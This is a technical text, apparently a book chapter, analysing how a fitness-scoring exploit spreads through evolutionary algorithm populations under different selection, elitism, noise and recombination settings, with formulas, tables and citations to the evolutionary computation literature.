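While the exploit is rare, its family grows by a factor of about e^c₀ per generation of n births, where c₀ is the number of copies the top-ranked candidate expects from a full round of parent selection. Goldberg and Deb assume that growth continues at this rate until the population is full, which gives

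t* ≈ ln(n − 1) / c₀

With c₀ = 2, the strongest linear ranking, an exploit fills a population of 1,000 in about 3.5 generations, compared with 12.8 generations under generational selection with the same preference for high-ranking parents.

This formula slightly underestimates the time. As the exploit spreads, its copies compete with one another for the chance to become parents, so growth slows before the end. Rudolph's exact calculation includes this effect. He uses binary tournaments to choose parents, which have the same expected result as linear ranking with c₀ = 2. If i candidates have the exploit, the next parent has it with probability i(2n − i)/n². The number of exploits increases only when that happens, so the average wait for the next copy is n²/(i(2n − i)) births. Adding the waits from the first copy to the last gives

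E(T) = (n/2) × (H − 1/n)

E(T) is the expected number of births, and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(2n − 1). For 1,000 candidates, E(T) is about 4,090 births, or 4.1 generations.

The exploit spreads slowly at first and much faster later. The first additional copy takes 500 births on average. It takes about 3,540 births for the exploit to reach half the population, but only 550 more to fill the rest. Near the end, almost every parent is an exploit and almost every birth replaces one of the few remaining honest candidates.

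Deleting the worst candidate at every birth has a large effect even if the algorithm chooses parents at random (c₀ = 1). Adding the waits in the same way then gives a takeover time of 7.5 generations, still much shorter than with generational binary tournaments. Weakening parent selection can therefore fail to slow an exploit if the algorithm still deletes the worst candidate.

Smith's *On Replacement Strategies in Steady State Evolutionary Algorithms* compares several rules for removing a candidate to make room for a child, while keeping the same rule for choosing parents. The table shows the results of his formulas for 1,000 candidates and binary tournaments, with Goldberg and Deb's generational result for comparison. Smith's versions of tournament, oldest-first and random removal never remove the last copy of the best candidate.

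| Which candidates the algorithm removes | Takeover time in generations |
|---|---|
| The worst in the population | 4.1 |
| The loser of a second binary tournament | 7.5 |
| The oldest | about 7.5 |
| All parents at once (generational) | 12.8 |
| One chosen at random | 15.0 |

Removing the oldest candidate doesn't depend on score, and each candidate stays for n births, as in a generational search, yet takeover takes only about three-fifths as long. According to Smith, this is because a steady-state algorithm can use a good candidate as a parent as soon as it appears, while a generational algorithm can't use it until the next round. Random removal loses this advantage because it deletes exploits more often as they become common.

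These results complicate Goldberg and Deb's explanation of Genitor's success. Darrell Whitley, who invented Genitor, had reported good results with it, and some researchers thought that overlapping generations might have a special advantage. Goldberg and Deb found no support for this idea. They argued that high growth rates could account for the results, and that larger tournaments or other strong selection rules should reproduce them, though they didn't test this. Their argument about growth rates may well be right, and a seven-way tournament comes close to Genitor's takeover time. But Smith's comparison shows that overlap can itself speed up growth, because children can breed right away.

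Rudolph also measured how much of the population still differs from the best candidate during a takeover. For 1,000 candidates, his formula for replacing the worst gives an average of 83 per cent over all births before the population fills. For a rule that draws two candidates and overwrites the worse with the better, the average is 50 per cent. The first rule looks better for diversity on this measure, even though it finishes in 4.1 generations instead of 7.5, because the exploit spends most of that shorter time at low numbers. Rudolph warns that diversity is only vaguely defined here. The average also covers only the takeover itself, and once the population has filled, no candidate differs from the best.

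### How well the equations fit simulations

Goldberg and Deb compared their equations with selection-only simulations of proportionate selection, linear ranking, three-way tournaments and Genitor. The simulated shares closely followed the predicted curves in each case.

The approximations were less accurate than the original equations. For linear ranking at full strength, the smooth curve based on powers of e rose too quickly, while a version based on powers of 2 matched the early growth but took too long to finish. For a population of 1,000, the two give takeover times of 13.8 and 19.9 generations, compared with 12.8 from the original equation. The first is close mainly because its early and late errors cancel out. Iterating the original equation is therefore a better way to estimate when an exploit will reach, say, a tenth of the population.

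A more serious weakness of the comparison is that each graph shows only one representative run, which is enough to confirm the shape of a takeover but not to show how much takeover times vary. For proportionate and ranking selection, the simulations also used stochastic universal sampling, which removes much of the chance variation that independent draws would produce.

Smith tested his predictions much more thoroughly, running each steady-state algorithm 1,000 times for each population size from 2 to 1,000. The simulations confirmed his predictions where he had an exact model. He had only an approximation for cases where the algorithm removed the oldest candidate, and it overestimated the average takeover time by less than one standard deviation at every population size.

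His formulas also give the standard deviation of the takeover time. For a population of 1,000, it is about 640 births, or 0.64 generations, when the algorithm chooses parents by binary tournaments and removes the worst candidate. About three-fifths of the variance comes from the wait for the exploit's first additional copy. Once the exploit has a few dozen copies, the rest of the takeover is much more predictable. In two runs of the same search, the exploit can therefore spread at almost the same speed but start spreading at noticeably different times.

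### From selection alone to a real search

Takeover time is calculated as if every copy were perfect. In a real search, mutation and recombination can break an exploit as the algorithm copies it, which lowers its growth rate and may stop it from filling the population. Most of the formulas also replace random outcomes with averages, but a new exploit can disappear by chance before multiplying. Rudolph points out that an average takeover time is meaningless for selection rules that can lose every copy of the best candidate, because in some runs the takeover never happens.

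A fixed set of candidates also rules out new discoveries. Goldberg and Deb say a real search won't reach the best possible solution in the few generations their formulas give, because it first has to assemble that solution from parts. They suggest using takeover time as a rough guide to how long a search can run before mutation becomes its main source of new candidates.

Takeover time is also roughly the time available for honest candidates to produce a solution that outscores the exploit. With binary tournaments and a population of 1,000, the search scores about 8,600 candidates without the exploit in the first 12 generations of the takeover. With seven-way tournaments, which select more strongly, it scores only about 2,700 in the first four. If each of these candidates has a one in 10,000 chance of being an honest solution that beats the exploit, the chance that at least one appears is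 58 per cent with binary tournaments and 24 per cent with seven-way tournaments. The new solution would also start as a single copy, and selection would have to spread it through a population already full of exploits.

A shorter takeover time doesn't reliably lead to better or worse solutions, either. Alfonso and colleagues tested tournaments of 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20 candidates on four standard mathematical functions, using populations of 80 with mutation and recombination. For that population size, the takeover formula gives 8.5 generations for the smallest tournament and 2.0 for the largest. On one function with many peaks, four-way tournaments did best, with an average error of 0.9 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent for proportionate selection. On a harder function, the best tournament size was three, but its average error of 4.2 per cent was worse than the 3.4 per cent for proportionate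 selection. These differences are weak evidence for any particular choice, because each setting had only 20 runs and the results varied widely.

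## When a discovered exploit fails to spread

The takeover formulas describe an exploit that never dies out by chance, passes intact to every child and gets the same top score each time the search measures it. Real exploits can fail in any of these ways. Whether they do depends on the selection rule, and a setting that only slightly slows an exploit's spread in the formulas may eliminate a real one.

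### Early loss

Suppose a search without elitism has just produced one exploit among 1,000 candidates. The search fills each parent slot with the winner of an independent tournament and copies each winner perfectly. The exploit wins every tournament it enters, but the number it enters depends on chance. Because there are many tournaments and the exploit has a small chance of entering each one, its number of copies closely follows a Poisson distribution with mean s, the tournament size. The probability that it leaves no copies is therefore about e^(−s).

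An exploit that gets one or two copies can still disappear a generation later. Let q be the probability that its whole family eventually dies out. If the exploit leaves k copies, each starts a family of its own, and all k families must die out, which has probability q^k. Averaging q^k over the Poisson distribution gives

q = e^(s(q − 1))

The equation always has the solution q = 1. When s is greater than one, it also has a smaller solution, which is the probability of early loss.

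| Tournament size | No copies in the next generation | Family eventually dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5% | 20.3% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 7 | 0.09% | 0.09% |

Even with binary tournaments, the risk of losing the exploit falls quickly. About two-thirds of the losses happen in the first generation. Once the exploit has five copies, the chance of losing it is about 1 in 3,000.

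A perfectly copied exploit runs no such risk if every candidate enters exactly two tournaments, because it then always leaves two copies.

Early loss is much more common when the exploit has only a small advantage, as it can under proportionate selection. If its expected number of copies is s = 1 + a, where a is small, expanding the exponential gives a survival probability of about 2a. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane obtained this result in 1927 for a favourable mutation in a large natural population. An exploit that scores 101 when everyone else scores 100 has a survival probability of about 2 per cent, so a search would have to discover it about fifty times, on average, before it became established. The approximation fails for large advantages. At a = 0.5 it gives a survival probability of 100 per cent, while the full equation gives 58 per cent.

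An exploit has no advantage when the score has a ceiling, such as 100 per cent of tests passed, and honest solutions have already reached it. It can then spread only by chance. In the equal-score runs of Gulayeva and colleagues, the share of candidates that left a copy didn't depend on tournament size when the algorithm drew contestants independently, so larger tournaments don't help an exploit that only ties with its rivals. If each candidate enters a fixed number of tournaments, that share falls from 75 per cent for tournaments of two to about 65 per cent for tournaments of ten. In a population of 1,000 tied candidates, a new exploit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of eventually replacing the rest, because every candidate has the same chance.

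Steady-state algorithms can lose a top scorer even more often than generational ones. Rudolph analysed a rule that copies the winner of a binary tournament over a randomly chosen member of the population. At each birth, a lone exploit has about a 2/n chance of being copied and a 1/n chance of being overwritten. The next thing that happens to it is therefore a copy with probability two-thirds and deletion with probability one-third, so

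q = 1/3 + (2/3)q²

and q is one half. Rudolph's exact probability of takeover is (n + 1)/(2n), or 50.05 per cent for a population of 1,000. The generational search loses only 20 per cent of such exploits because every candidate stays for one full round of parent selection, whereas random removal may delete a candidate before it has had a chance to breed.

The exploit is almost never lost if the algorithm removes the loser of a second binary tournament. A lone exploit can lose that tournament only if the algorithm draws it twice, and Rudolph's transition probabilities put the loss at about one run in 2,000. He considers any rule that can lose the best candidate questionable, which makes sense when the score is accurate. Even when the score is inaccurate, early loss is a weak safeguard because it removes new, real improvements just as often as exploits.

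Chance loss protects a search only against exploits that mutation rarely finds. With binary tournaments, if mutation finds the same exploit three times independently, all three lineages die out less than 1 per cent of the time.

### Fragile exploits

The inheritance rate, h, is the probability that a child of a program with the exploit still has the working exploit after mutation and recombination. In a program of 100 instructions, each with a 1 per cent chance of mutating, h is 99 per cent if the exploit depends on one instruction, 74 per cent if it depends on thirty, and 37 per cent if it depends on all of them.

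With tournaments of size s, a rare exploit leaves s children on average, and it still works in a fraction h of them. It can spread only if s × h is greater than one. Binary tournaments eliminate any exploit that breaks in more than half of its children. For seven-way tournaments, the threshold is six-sevenths.

Exploits that pass this threshold don't necessarily fill the population. If P is the exploit's current share, the expected share in the next generation is

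P′ = h × (1 − (1 − P)^s)

The part in brackets is the share of parents with the exploit. Growth slows as copies of the exploit meet one another in tournaments, and it stops when P′ = P. For binary tournaments, that happens at

P = 2 − 1/h

This share is 89 per cent when h is 0.9 and only 33 per cent when h is 0.6.

Truncation selection has a different threshold. If a share T of the population reproduces, each carrier of a rare exploit has 1/T children on average. A proportion h of those children keep the exploit, so it spreads if h is greater than T. Carriers continue to average 1/T children each as the exploit becomes more common, until they fill all the parent slots. From then on, a proportion h of all children carry the exploit.

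The table gives the exploit's long-run share of a large population, assuming broken copies don't regain the exploit. It pairs each tournament size with a truncation setting of similar selection intensity.

| Inheritance rate | s = 2 | T = 0.65 | s = 4 | T = 0.35 | s = 7 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 89% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 0% | 58% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
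| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 46% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% | 27% | 30% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Some fragile exploits survive under strong selection but die out under weak selection. An exploit with an inheritance rate of 0.3 disappears under binary tournaments but holds about 27 per cent of the population under seven-way tournaments. In the takeover formulas, the same increase in tournament size only made the sweep about three times faster.

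Fragility also makes early loss more likely, because it lowers the mean number of working copies to s × h. With binary tournaments and independent draws, the chance of losing a new exploit rises from 20 per cent with perfect copying to 27 per cent at h = 0.9 and 69 per cent at h = 0.6. If every candidate enters exactly two tournaments, the exploit is lost only if each of its two copies either breaks at once or dies out later. The probability of this is ((1 − h)/h)², which is 1.2 per cent at h = 0.9 and 44 per cent at h = 0.6.

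Goldberg and Deb made a similar calculation for useful combinations of parts, which they wanted to survive recombination. Their net growth factor is the growth due to selection multiplied by the probability that the combination survives copying. For Genitor at its strongest setting, selection gives a factor of about 7.4, so by their formula a combination can grow even if copying destroys it up to 86.5 per cent of the time. They note that selection this strong also leads to more premature convergence. The same calculation applies to a combination that triggers a bug in the simulator.

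Their formula, however, underestimates how fast a rare exploit spreads in Genitor. It applies the copying loss to the exploit's whole family in every generation, but Genitor leaves existing candidates unchanged and mutates only the new child. The family therefore grows by a factor of about e^(2h) per generation, where h is the inheritance rate, rather than the predicted h × e². At an inheritance rate of 13.5 per cent, where the formula predicts no growth, the family still grows by about 31 per cent per generation.

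Exploits are probably lost to fragility less often than honest solutions are. They are often simpler, as Lehman and colleagues observe, and a trait that depends on fewer parts is more likely to be passed on intact. Most small changes to one of Sims's falling creatures would leave it tall and stiff, but many changes to a crawling creature would stop it from crawling.

When copying errors break an exploit more often than they break honest solutions, proportionate selection can favour the honest solutions despite their lower scores. Suppose the honest solutions score 100 and copy correctly 95 per cent of the time, and broken copies score zero. The average score settles at 95. An exploit scoring 150 then gets about 1.58 copies per generation, but if only 60 per cent of them work, its family shrinks by about 5 per cent each generation. Claus Wilke and colleagues called an effect of this kind "survival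 of the flattest", because the winner sits on a low, broad fitness peak where mutations do little harm.

Binary tournaments don't give honest solutions this advantage. The same exploit gets two copies on average, and 1.2 of them work, so it spreads no matter how reliably its rivals copy. The equation for its share doesn't include the rivals' scores or inheritance rates.

### What elitism changes

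Elitism protects a top-scoring exploit from early loss and gives it a new chance to start a lasting lineage in every generation. With binary tournaments and an inheritance rate of 0.6, each chance succeeds 31 per cent of the time, so the exploit becomes established after about three generations on average.

A very fragile exploit doesn't take over even when one copy is always kept. At h = 0.4, binary tournaments give each exploit an average of only 0.8 working copies. The protected copy keeps producing short-lived families, and the average number of exploits settles at 1/(1 − 0.8), or five, in a population of 1,000. The best score in every generation would come from an exploit, although about 995 candidates would not have it.

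Stronger forms of elitism remove the inheritance threshold. In plus selection, parents and children compete together for places in the next generation. Working exploits stay because they have the top score, and broken copies don't displace them. If each parent has seven children on average and only a tenth of them inherit the exploit, the number of candidates with the exploit grows by a factor of 1.7 per generation at first. If that rate held until the exploit filled a population of 1,000, takeover would take about 13 generations. In comma selection, only the children compete and a seventh of them survive, so the number of candidates with the same exploit falls by 30 per cent per generation.

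Genitor has the same property as plus selection because it always deletes the worst candidate. The number of exploits increases only when a birth produces a working copy, so at an inheritance rate of h, each increase takes 1/h times as long. In a population of 1,000, takeover takes 4.1 generations with perfect inheritance, about 14 at h = 0.3 and 41 at h = 0.1. The exploit still eventually fills the population, whereas under generational tournaments its share can never stay above h.

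Mathematicians who work on evolutionary algorithms have studied the same issue using local optima, which are candidates that score higher than all similar ones but lower than the best possible solution. A narrow exploit is a local optimum that stops working after almost any change.

*Plus Strategies are Exponentially Slower for Planted Optima of Random Height* (Lengler, Schiller and Sieberling, 2024) compares plus and comma selection on a flawed version of onemax, in which an n-bit string scores its number of 1s and a small random fraction of strings receive a bonus on top. In each generation, one parent produces several children. Comma selection always replaces the parent with the best child, while plus selection keeps the parent unless a child scores at least as well.

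When the bonuses have random sizes, plus selection becomes trapped. Once it finds a string with a bonus, it is more likely to find a string with a slightly larger bonus than one with more 1s. Each such step makes the next escape harder and usually moves the search further from the intended solution. For bonuses with an exponential or normal distribution, Lengler and colleagues prove that plus selection's search time grows faster than any power of n. Comma selection with suitable settings still needs only about n log n evaluations.

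Plus selection performs much better if every flawed string gets the same bonus. Lengler and colleagues describe earlier work showing that plus selection then takes at most about n log n times as long as comma selection. Among strings with the bonus, those with more 1s still score higher, so the search continues to improve at the intended task. An exploit that adds a fixed amount to an otherwise accurate score is therefore less harmful than one whose bonus can keep growing.

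Comma selection can escape a narrow peak because it discards the parent each generation and sometimes produces no exact copy of it. If mutation changes one bit on average, about 37 per cent of children are exact copies. With five children, there is a 10 per cent chance that none is exact, so the search leaves the peak after about ten generations on average. With 20 children, the chance is about 1 in 10,000. The number of children therefore has to be small enough for the search to leave the peak, but large enough for it to keep honest progress.

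### Holding an exploit at a small share

A search with a larger population could keep some exploits while the other candidates continue to improve. This depends on how many copies the best honest candidate gets. In a binary tournament, that candidate beats every opponent except an exploit, so while it is rare it gets about 2 × (1 − P) copies on average, where P is the exploit's share of the population. If P is above one half, it averages fewer than one copy, even before mutation breaks any.

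The exploit's long-run share under binary tournaments is one half when its inheritance rate is two-thirds. *Self-adaptation of Mutation Rates in Non-elitist Populations* (2016) proves a matching theorem for a population that starts entirely on a false peak. If the average number of mutated bits is below ln(3/2), or about 0.41, more than two-thirds of the peak's children are exact copies. The population then almost certainly stays trapped for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the string.

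Stronger selection makes this kind of coexistence harder. Against an exploit with an inheritance rate of 0.6, the best honest candidate gets about 1.33 copies under binary tournaments but only 0.29 under four-way tournaments. Its family can grow only under binary tournaments, and only if more than three-quarters of its children inherit what made it good.

In tournament selection, each copy of a candidate leaves fewer descendants as the copies become common. Dang, Eremeev and Lehre (2021) used this property in *Non-elitist evolutionary algorithms excel in fitness landscapes with sparse deceptive regions* to prove that a search can get past false peaks. To do so, a useful new candidate must be able to multiply while it is rare, and the population on a false peak must stop growing before it crowds out everything else. Tournaments allow both. Under truncation selection, each surviving copy leaves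 the same number of descendants until the copies fill the parent slots, so an exploit either dies out or takes every slot.

The proof covers problems where false peaks are sparse, meaning few mutations lead from one point on a peak to another, while the route to the true optimum is broad enough that many mutations do no harm. On these problems, elitist algorithms can take exponential time, while three-way tournaments without elitism need only polynomial time with a suitable mutation rate.

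This balance can be delicate. In one setting from Dang and colleagues, which uses three-way tournaments and changes an average of 1.09812 bits per child, about 33.35 per cent of children are exact copies. An exploit that can't tolerate any change therefore has a growth factor of only 1.0005 and barely persists. On the honest route, at least a quarter of single-bit changes are harmless, which raises the factor to about 1.27, so honest solutions multiply. The proof gives sufficient conditions, so other settings may also work, but a designer would rarely know the inheritance rates well enough to choose a mutation rate this precisely.

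Too much mutation also destroys good solutions. *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima* (2020) reports a result by Lehre for comma selection with an average of one changed bit per child. If more than about 37 per cent of the children are kept, finding the best solution takes exponential time on a very broad class of problems. About 37 per cent of children are exact copies at that mutation rate, so this is the same threshold, h = T, applied to the solution the designer wants.

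Results for other problems are less encouraging. Dang and colleagues cite an analysis in which comma selection has no advantage at any mutation rate on Jump, a standard test function. *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?* (2023) concludes that the few results on non-elitist evolutionary algorithms are not very conclusive. Some designs try to avoid the trade-off. *Fast non-elitist evolutionary algorithms with power-law ranking selection* proves that one form of ranking is fast on easy problems and can still escape certain local optima that trap elitist searches for exponential time. These are all theorems about bit strings with known peaks, and none measures how often exploits in real searches are narrow enough to escape from.

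### Unreliable scores

Random error in the score slows the spread of an exploit whose lead is small. Suppose all the honest candidates have the same true score, the exploit's is one point higher, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The exploit beats an honest opponent 76 per cent of the time. Under binary tournaments, its growth factor is therefore about 1.52 instead of two, and its chance of early loss doubles to about 40 per cent.

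Noise and fragility reinforce each other. An exploit with an inheritance rate of 0.6 would leave 1.2 working copies and persist if scoring were perfect, but with this much noise it leaves only 0.91 and dies out. Noise of one or two points hardly affects an exploit that leads by thousands of points, however.

Rudolph analyses a steady-state algorithm in which noise acts directly on survival. The algorithm draws a few candidates and copies the best over the worst, but with probability α it copies the worst over the best. If α is below one half, the best candidate takes over a large population with probability (1 − 2α)/(1 − α). It therefore disappears in about 11 per cent of runs when the error rate α is 10 per cent, and in a third of runs when α is 25 per cent. The number of candidates drawn doesn't affect these results, because larger draws raise the chances of a correct and an incorrect replacement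 by the same factor.

Designers often score each candidate several times and average the results. This reduces noise, but it also helps an exploit spread if it works every time. In the example above, averaging four measurements halves the random error and raises the exploit's growth factor from 1.52 to 1.84.

Averaging can help an exploit spread even if it usually fails. Suppose an exploit has a 1 per cent chance of scoring a million in each evaluation and otherwise scores zero, while honest candidates score 50. With one evaluation per candidate, binary tournaments give it about 0.02 copies per generation. If the designer averages 100 evaluations, one success is enough to beat every honest candidate. The chance of at least one success is 63 per cent, so the exploit gets about 1.27 copies and can spread. If the designer used the median of the 100 scores instead, the exploit would almost always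 score zero.

Taking the worst of several scores is stricter still. If an exploit works with probability w each time, it works in all m evaluations with probability w^m. An exploit that works 90 per cent of the time and always passes to its children can spread under binary tournaments if the search scores each candidate six times, but not seven. Under seven-way tournaments, stopping it takes 19 evaluations per candidate. Using the worst score also penalizes legitimate solutions that occasionally have a bad run, so it might remove useful candidates along with the exploit.

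Repeated scoring needs to include the candidates that elitism protects. If an exploit succeeds once by luck and the algorithm stores that score, it will keep the candidate indefinitely and may return it as the search's best result. If the algorithm re-scored protected candidates in every generation, the first re-scoring would expose the exploit 99 per cent of the time.

None of this works on a flaw that gives the same wrong score every time. Lengler and colleagues call such errors frozen, unlike noise that changes between evaluations. The bonuses in their test problem are frozen, and so was the loophole in Sims's simulation if each creature started from the same position. A tall creature would then have fallen over the same way and received the same score on every run.

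## Premature convergence, and whether repairing the score undoes it

When a loophole gives the same wrong score every time, the designer has to change the score itself. That removes the exploit's advantage, but it doesn't bring back the candidates that selection discarded while the exploit spread. How much the designer can recover depends on what the population still contains when the score is repaired.

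### Convergence, drift and stalling

Premature convergence happens when a population loses its variety before the search has found a good solution to the intended task. *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* (2026) describes a common cause. A few candidates in the random starting population score far above the rest, their descendants fill the population, and the search gets stuck near their score because all the other genes have been lost.

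A takeover is premature only if the winner is a suboptimal solution. If the winner is an excellent walker, a population full of its copies is what the designer wanted. *Evolutionary Landscape and Management of Population Diversity* (2015) uses "gene convergence" for the loss of variety and "premature convergence" for settling on a suboptimal solution. Measuring how similar the candidates are can detect only gene convergence, because it doesn't show how good their solution is.

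Whether a gene counts as converged depends on a convention. *Metaheuristic Approaches to Realistic Portfolio Optimization* defines a gene as converged when 95 per cent of the population share the same value. In a population of 1,000, up to 50 candidates can still carry a different value, and the designer might need those candidates after repairing the score.

Random drift can also make a population uniform, and Gulayeva and colleagues warn that this can cause premature convergence when selection is weak. Drift is usually recognizable because it is much slower than the spread of an exploit. It takes roughly 2,000 generations to make a population of 1,000 uniform, whereas an exploit takes about 13 under binary tournaments.

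A search can also stop improving while its population is still varied. *Stagnation in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Zhou, 2025) defines stagnation as a best solution that stays the same over time. One cause is too much mutation, which breaks good genes as fast as selection collects them. *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* calls this "mutation stall". Lowering the mutation rate may restart a search stalled by too much mutation, but it would make things worse for a converged population.

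Zhou also argues that a stagnant individual can help the whole population converge, and that convergence doesn't guarantee even a local optimum. A candidate whose exploit earns the maximum score is an example of such an individual, because no new candidate can outscore it while its copies spread.

Without mutation, lost variety never returns, and *Degree of population diversity*, a theoretical study of genetic algorithms, proves that variety then falls to zero with probability one. *Diversity Handling In Evolutionary Landscape* (2014) restates a related limit. If the population still varies at δ positions in a bit string, recombination alone can reach at most 2^δ strings, or about a million when δ is 20. Once a single exploit has filled the population, recombination can only produce that exploit again.

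Whether an exploit's takeover counts as premature depends on whether the designer judges it by the score or the goal. Suppose Karl Sims had capped the size of his creatures, and no creature under the cap could outscore the tallest one that fell over. A population full of these creatures would have the highest possible score, so the search would have succeeded by that measure. Judged by the goal, it would have converged prematurely, because it would have lost its variety before producing anything that could crawl. A convergence test that uses only the score couldn't detect this failure.

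### What spreads with the exploit

When an exploit takes over a population, it displaces partial solutions as well as complete ones. Recombination could eventually have joined the good parts of the partial solutions, but none of them scores well enough on its own to compete with the exploit.

The population instead gets whatever else the first creature to use the exploit happened to have. A falling creature needs a tall, stiff body, but its descendants also inherit its particular joints and neural network. Biologists call this hitchhiking. Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974), in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, calculated how much variety it removes.

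Their model follows a favourable mutation that arises in one individual, and a neutral gene variant that this individual lacks. As the mutation spreads, the variant becomes rarer, although selection never acts on it directly. It can survive only if recombination moves it onto a chromosome that carries the mutation. Let c be the chance per generation that recombination separates the two sites, a the mutation's advantage and N the population size. When the result is small, the variant keeps about this fraction of its original frequency:

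(c / a) × ln N

In a population of a million, if the loophole gives a 10 per cent advantage and the chance of recombination is 1 in 10,000, the variant keeps only about 1.4 per cent of its original frequency. A stronger advantage leaves less time for recombination to preserve it.

The formula assumes a small advantage, so it doesn't apply directly to a tournament that doubles an exploit's copies each generation, but the same reasoning does. Suppose the first exploit lacks a useful part found among the honest candidates, and this part has no effect on the exploit's score. Let c now be the chance that an exploit's child takes this part from a second, randomly chosen parent. If c is small, the fraction of the part's original frequency that survives is about c times the sum of the honest candidates' shares of the population in each generation of the takeover. For a population of 1,000, that sum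 is 8.6 with binary tournaments and 2.7 with seven-way tournaments.

With c at 1 per cent, the part therefore keeps about 8 per cent of its frequency under binary tournaments and 3 per cent under seven-way tournaments. If children take each part from either parent at random, c is a half, and the full calculation shows the part keeping 99 and 83 per cent. In a search that uses only mutation, it keeps none. Recombination can preserve much of the part's frequency, provided that mixing two designs doesn't break either the exploit or the part.

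Maynard Smith and Haigh estimate that the chance of losing every copy of a variant maintained by weaker selection is about e^(−Nc). The size of the mutation's advantage cancels out, because a faster sweep leaves less time for a rescue but gives each rescued copy a better chance of spreading. With 1,000 individuals, the estimate is 37 per cent when c is 1 in 1,000 and below 1 per cent when c is 1 in 200. Even one surviving copy may let the variant spread again if the repaired score rewards it.

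Biologists have disagreed about how much hitchhiking matters in nature. Ohta and Kimura thought it generally unimportant, and *The hitch-hiking effect*, a reply to them, accepts that the opposite conclusion depends on how strong selection is assumed to be overall. That dispute is about the combined effect of many sweeps in large populations, so it gives little reason to doubt the effect of one very strong sweep in a population of 1,000.

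Hitchhiking also slows searches whose score has no loophole. Mitchell and Forrest, in *Fitness Landscapes*, tested a genetic algorithm on 64-bit strings divided into eight blocks of eight bits. A string earned eight points for each block that was all 1s. They expected recombination to assemble the blocks quickly, but the algorithm needed about 60,000 evaluations on average. A much simpler search, which changes one random bit of a single string and keeps the result unless it scores worse, needed about 6,000.

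They attribute the slow progress at least partly to hitchhiking. When one string completed a block, its descendants spread through the population and carried along any 0s it had elsewhere. Those 0s replaced 1s that the other blocks needed, especially in positions close to the completed block.

Mitchell and Forrest also analysed an idealised algorithm that sets completed blocks aside and draws every new string at random. For N blocks of K bits, it needs about 2^K × (ln N + 0.577) evaluations, which is N times fewer than the simple search. In their problem, it needs about 680 evaluations and the simple search about 5,400. It is fast because its samples are independent, so a block it has already found has no effect on how it samples the others. No real search can do this, because it would need advance information about which blocks matter. For a practical algorithm, they recommend a population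 large enough, selection slow enough and mutation frequent enough that no position takes the same value in almost every string.

Unrelated traits spread through the population along with an exploit, just as they do with a completed block. The block remains useful, but the exploit is worth nothing once the score is repaired, and the population still has the unrelated traits.

### The window before takeover

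In a population of 1,000, the search evaluates about 12,800 candidates before takeover with binary tournaments and about 3,200 with sixteen-way tournaments. Only about 1,800 of those 3,200 don't carry the exploit.

An honest candidate that outscores the exploit can spread through the population as the exploit did, however late it appears. If one in 10,000 honest candidates outscores the exploit, the chance that the window produces one that also escapes early loss is about 50 per cent with binary tournaments and 16 per cent with sixteen-way tournaments. For that chance to reach 50 per cent with sixteen-way tournaments, about one honest candidate in 2,600 would have to outscore the exploit.

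These odds matter only if a candidate that does the task can outscore one that exploits the loophole, and none can when the loophole is an arithmetic error worth a million points.

An honest improvement that scores below the exploit can spread only for a while. Suppose it appears in the same generation as the exploit and beats every other honest candidate. After t generations, the share of the population without the exploit is (1 − 1/n)^(s^t), and the share with neither the exploit nor the improvement is (1 − 2/n)^(s^t). The improvement's share is the difference:

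(1 − 1/n)^(s^t) − (1 − 2/n)^(s^t)

With binary tournaments and 1,000 candidates, the improvement's share rises to 24 per cent at generation 9 and falls below 2 per cent by generation 12. If the improvement appears three generations after the exploit, its share never exceeds about 4 per cent, less than a fifth of the 24 per cent peak.

Population genetics has a similar result. *The reduction in fixation probability caused by substitutions at linked loci* concludes that hitchhiking may substantially impede the accumulation of weakly favoured adaptations, because more strongly favoured mutations nearby reduce their chance of becoming permanent. In an evolutionary search, the small improvements needed to build a complex honest solution are most exposed to this effect.

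### What the score curves show

A single copy of the exploit raises the best score immediately, but the mean rises only as copies spread. Suppose every candidate without the exploit scores 50, the exploit scores 101, and the search uses binary tournaments. At discovery, the best score jumps to 101, while the mean rises by only 0.05. The mean reaches 51.6 at generation 5, 70.4 at generation 9, 82.7 at generation 10 and 100.2 at generation 12.

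*Metaheuristic Approaches to Realistic Portfolio Optimization* notes that the average score approaches the best score as a population converges. In this example, the average score also shows the exploit's share of the population. At generation 9, the average has risen 40 per cent of the way from 50 to 101, and exploits make up 40 per cent of the population. This estimate is less exact when honest scores are also rising.

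An extreme exploit makes the mean harder to interpret. One candidate with a million points raises the mean of 1,000 candidates from 50 to about 1,050, so the mean also appears to jump on a graph scaled for honest scores. The median is more reliable because it stays at an honest score until exploits make up half the population.

If copying often breaks the exploit, the mean score may never reach the best score. The gap between the two curves then persists even though selection has removed nearly all the competing candidates.

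None of these curves can distinguish an exploit from a real improvement, because both would spread in the same way. But a sudden jump in the best score shows the designer when to look, and the lag in the mean or median shows roughly how much time is left before the new variant takes over the population.

### Closing the loophole in time

Under seven-way tournaments, a population can go from mostly honest to almost entirely exploits in one generation. The table shows what remains of 1,000 candidates depending on when the designer closes the loophole. The last column gives the share of surviving honest candidates that descend from the honest candidate that scored highest when the loophole was discovered. The figures assume that copying is perfect and that honest candidates all have different scores.

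| Tournament size | Generations after discovery | Still honest | Honest survivors from one ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 71% | 29% |
| 7 | 4 | 9% | 91% |
| 7 | 5 | None | – |
| 2 | 9 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 10 | 36% | 64% |
| 2 | 12 | 2% | 98% |

The last column matters as much as the share that is still honest. A repair at generation 4 under seven-way tournaments saves about 90 honest candidates, but around 82 of them are copies of a single candidate. Honest candidates also compete with one another while the exploit spreads, so the strongest honest family crowds out the rest.

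The exploit caused only part of that loss. If the search had never found the loophole, the best legitimate candidate would still have filled about 91 per cent of the population by generation 4, because seven-way tournaments remove variety quickly whichever candidate has the highest score. Mutation would add some variety back in either case.

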